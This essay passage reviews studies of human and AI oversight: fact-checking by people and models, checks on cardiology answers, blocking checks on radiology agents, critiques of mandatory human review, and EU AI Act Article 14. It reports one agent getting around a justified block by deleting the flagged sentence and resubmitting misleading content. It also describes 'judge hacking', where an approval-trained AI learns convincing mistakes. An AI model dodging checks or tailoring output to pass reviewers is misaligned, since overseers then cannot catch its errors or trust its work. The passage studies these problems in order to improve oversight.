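An organisation can use AI to choose what people check, instead of helping them check everything. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people did better, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's judgement for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy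 overall.

Combined accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people saw the web searches and quotations that the AI had collected but not its conclusions. Individual raters who saw only this evidence were right more often when the AI was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and showed no sign of doing worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained more when it was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence could evidently check it and reach their own conclusions.

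In a later round, the same pool of raters had become more accurate without help. Seeing the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

Sending only doubtful items to people also leaves many errors unseen. By a rough calculation from these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them among the 1,638 sentences that nobody checked.

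The warning can come from a second model instead of the AI's own confidence. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into separate claims, compared them with passages from the guidelines, and sent the rejected claims to be rewritten. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 check 300 of the claims that the smaller model had accepted, and it disputed 11.

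A doctor then reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of 89 chosen at random from the rest (2.2%). A doctor with time to check only 11 claims would do better to start with the disputed ones. Because the review included only 11 disputed claims, the true error rate among such claims could be anywhere from about 10% to 57%.

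But the doctor would still miss most of the errors. If 2.2% of the 289 undisputed claims were wrong, they would contain six or seven errors, about twice as many as the disputed claims. The second judge was also the model that had written the answers, so it may well have repeated some of its own mistakes when judging them.

The automatic corrections also had problems. The smaller model initially rejected 606 claims, but only 284 of them contradicted the guidelines. Among the claims it rejected in the final answers, 49 were real errors, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them, much as corrections in the hospital replays sometimes led to new risks. Masimov and colleagues report real errors in only 1.7% of final answers, but that figure excludes errors in claims the smaller model accepted. They estimate that about 450 of those 14,274 accepted claims were wrong.

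Eminovic and colleagues tested checks that could block an agent's action before it took effect. Fixed rules and a second AI together reduced the share of radiology jobs with a serious error from 19.4% to 13.2%. About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. A person who had to review every block would mostly see false alarms, and people who see many false alarms learn to click past warnings. In 24% of the jobs with a justified block, a serious error remained, for example because the agent removed the blocked sentence and resubmitted the misleading content.

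### Does review protect people or only reassure them?

Green argues that requiring human review of an algorithm often only reassures people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Requiring human review can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person who approved its output. Green proposes that agencies first show evidence that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned human review works, and that the public then have a chance to review and reject the proposal.

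The opposing view is that review works when experts have independent information, enough time and an output they can check. The call workers who rejected wrong scores in Allegheny County had independent information, as did the radiologists who dismissed most of the AI's flags in the GEMINI study.

Experiments with planted errors support Green's view most strongly. They directly measure how often people catch errors, but often withhold information people would have at work. The opposing view relies more on field studies, where people have that information but nobody knows the outcome of many cases they rejected. The call workers' decisions would also have looked much the same if they had ignored the scores.

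Having independent information isn't enough either, since the medical students followed wrong alerts despite having a reliable drug reference. Such information probably protects people best when they come across it in their ordinary work, as the call workers did.

Green's claim about false reassurance is harder to test, because it concerns what organisations and the public do once a reviewer is in place. The German savings-bank study offers some support, because customers followed advice more closely after it had been reviewed, even though the review hadn't improved the advice on average. No study described here measured whether agencies adopt worse algorithms because a person will check them.

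Agents that work in many steps often don't meet the conditions of the more hopeful view. The reviewer usually relies mainly on the agent's own account of what it did, as in the shopping cart example. A ten-step job also gives the reviewer ten things to check in the time once spent on a single finding. An organisation could help by showing the reviewer original records instead of summaries, and by pausing the agent before actions that are hard to reverse.

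### From clinicians to people who supervise AI

Some findings about clinicians should also apply to people who supervise AI agents. Both groups accept plausible outputs, have trouble noticing what is missing, and gain confidence when an AI agrees with them, even if it only repeats their mistake. False overturns also reduce accuracy in the same way whether the reviewer is a radiologist or an engineer.

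The catch rates don't apply directly to oversight of AI that works in many steps. A radiologist has years of training and can look at the scan, whereas the judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had to evaluate claims about COVID-19 using only the AIs' arguments, not the scientific articles behind them. Most participants in debate experiments are members of the public, so we may learn little from their results about how a specialist would do. The results may still be a fair guide to how people would do when supervising an AI that knows far more than they do.

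The AI's errors may also differ. Unlike a tumour detector, which doesn't adapt to the radiologist who uses it, an AI trained on human approval can learn to produce whatever reviewers tend to approve, including convincing mistakes. Carro and colleagues call this judge hacking. A catch rate measured before such training could therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch afterwards.

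People who supervise AI also have an advantage over clinicians, because they can easily repeat the AI's work. In the cardiology study, a single run of the checking model found 36% to 41% of the confirmed errors, and three runs combined found 71% to 80%. Those percentages leave out errors that no run flagged, and the extra runs would also have produced more false alarms. Developers can also insert known errors into an agent's work and rerun it hundreds of times without endangering a patient.

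### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The EU has made human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the relevant rule, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

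- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The law firm Cobalt reports that the rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to high-risk systems built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

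Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since students in the flight and prescribing experiments followed wrong advice despite warnings to double-check. Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective could be a much stronger safeguard, but the article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors are caught. A company could meet the requirement on paper with an override button and a training course.

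For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 says two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer caught half of the false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, a quarter would get past both. Two people who start from the same match on the same screen will probably share some mistakes, so more than a quarter would likely get through.
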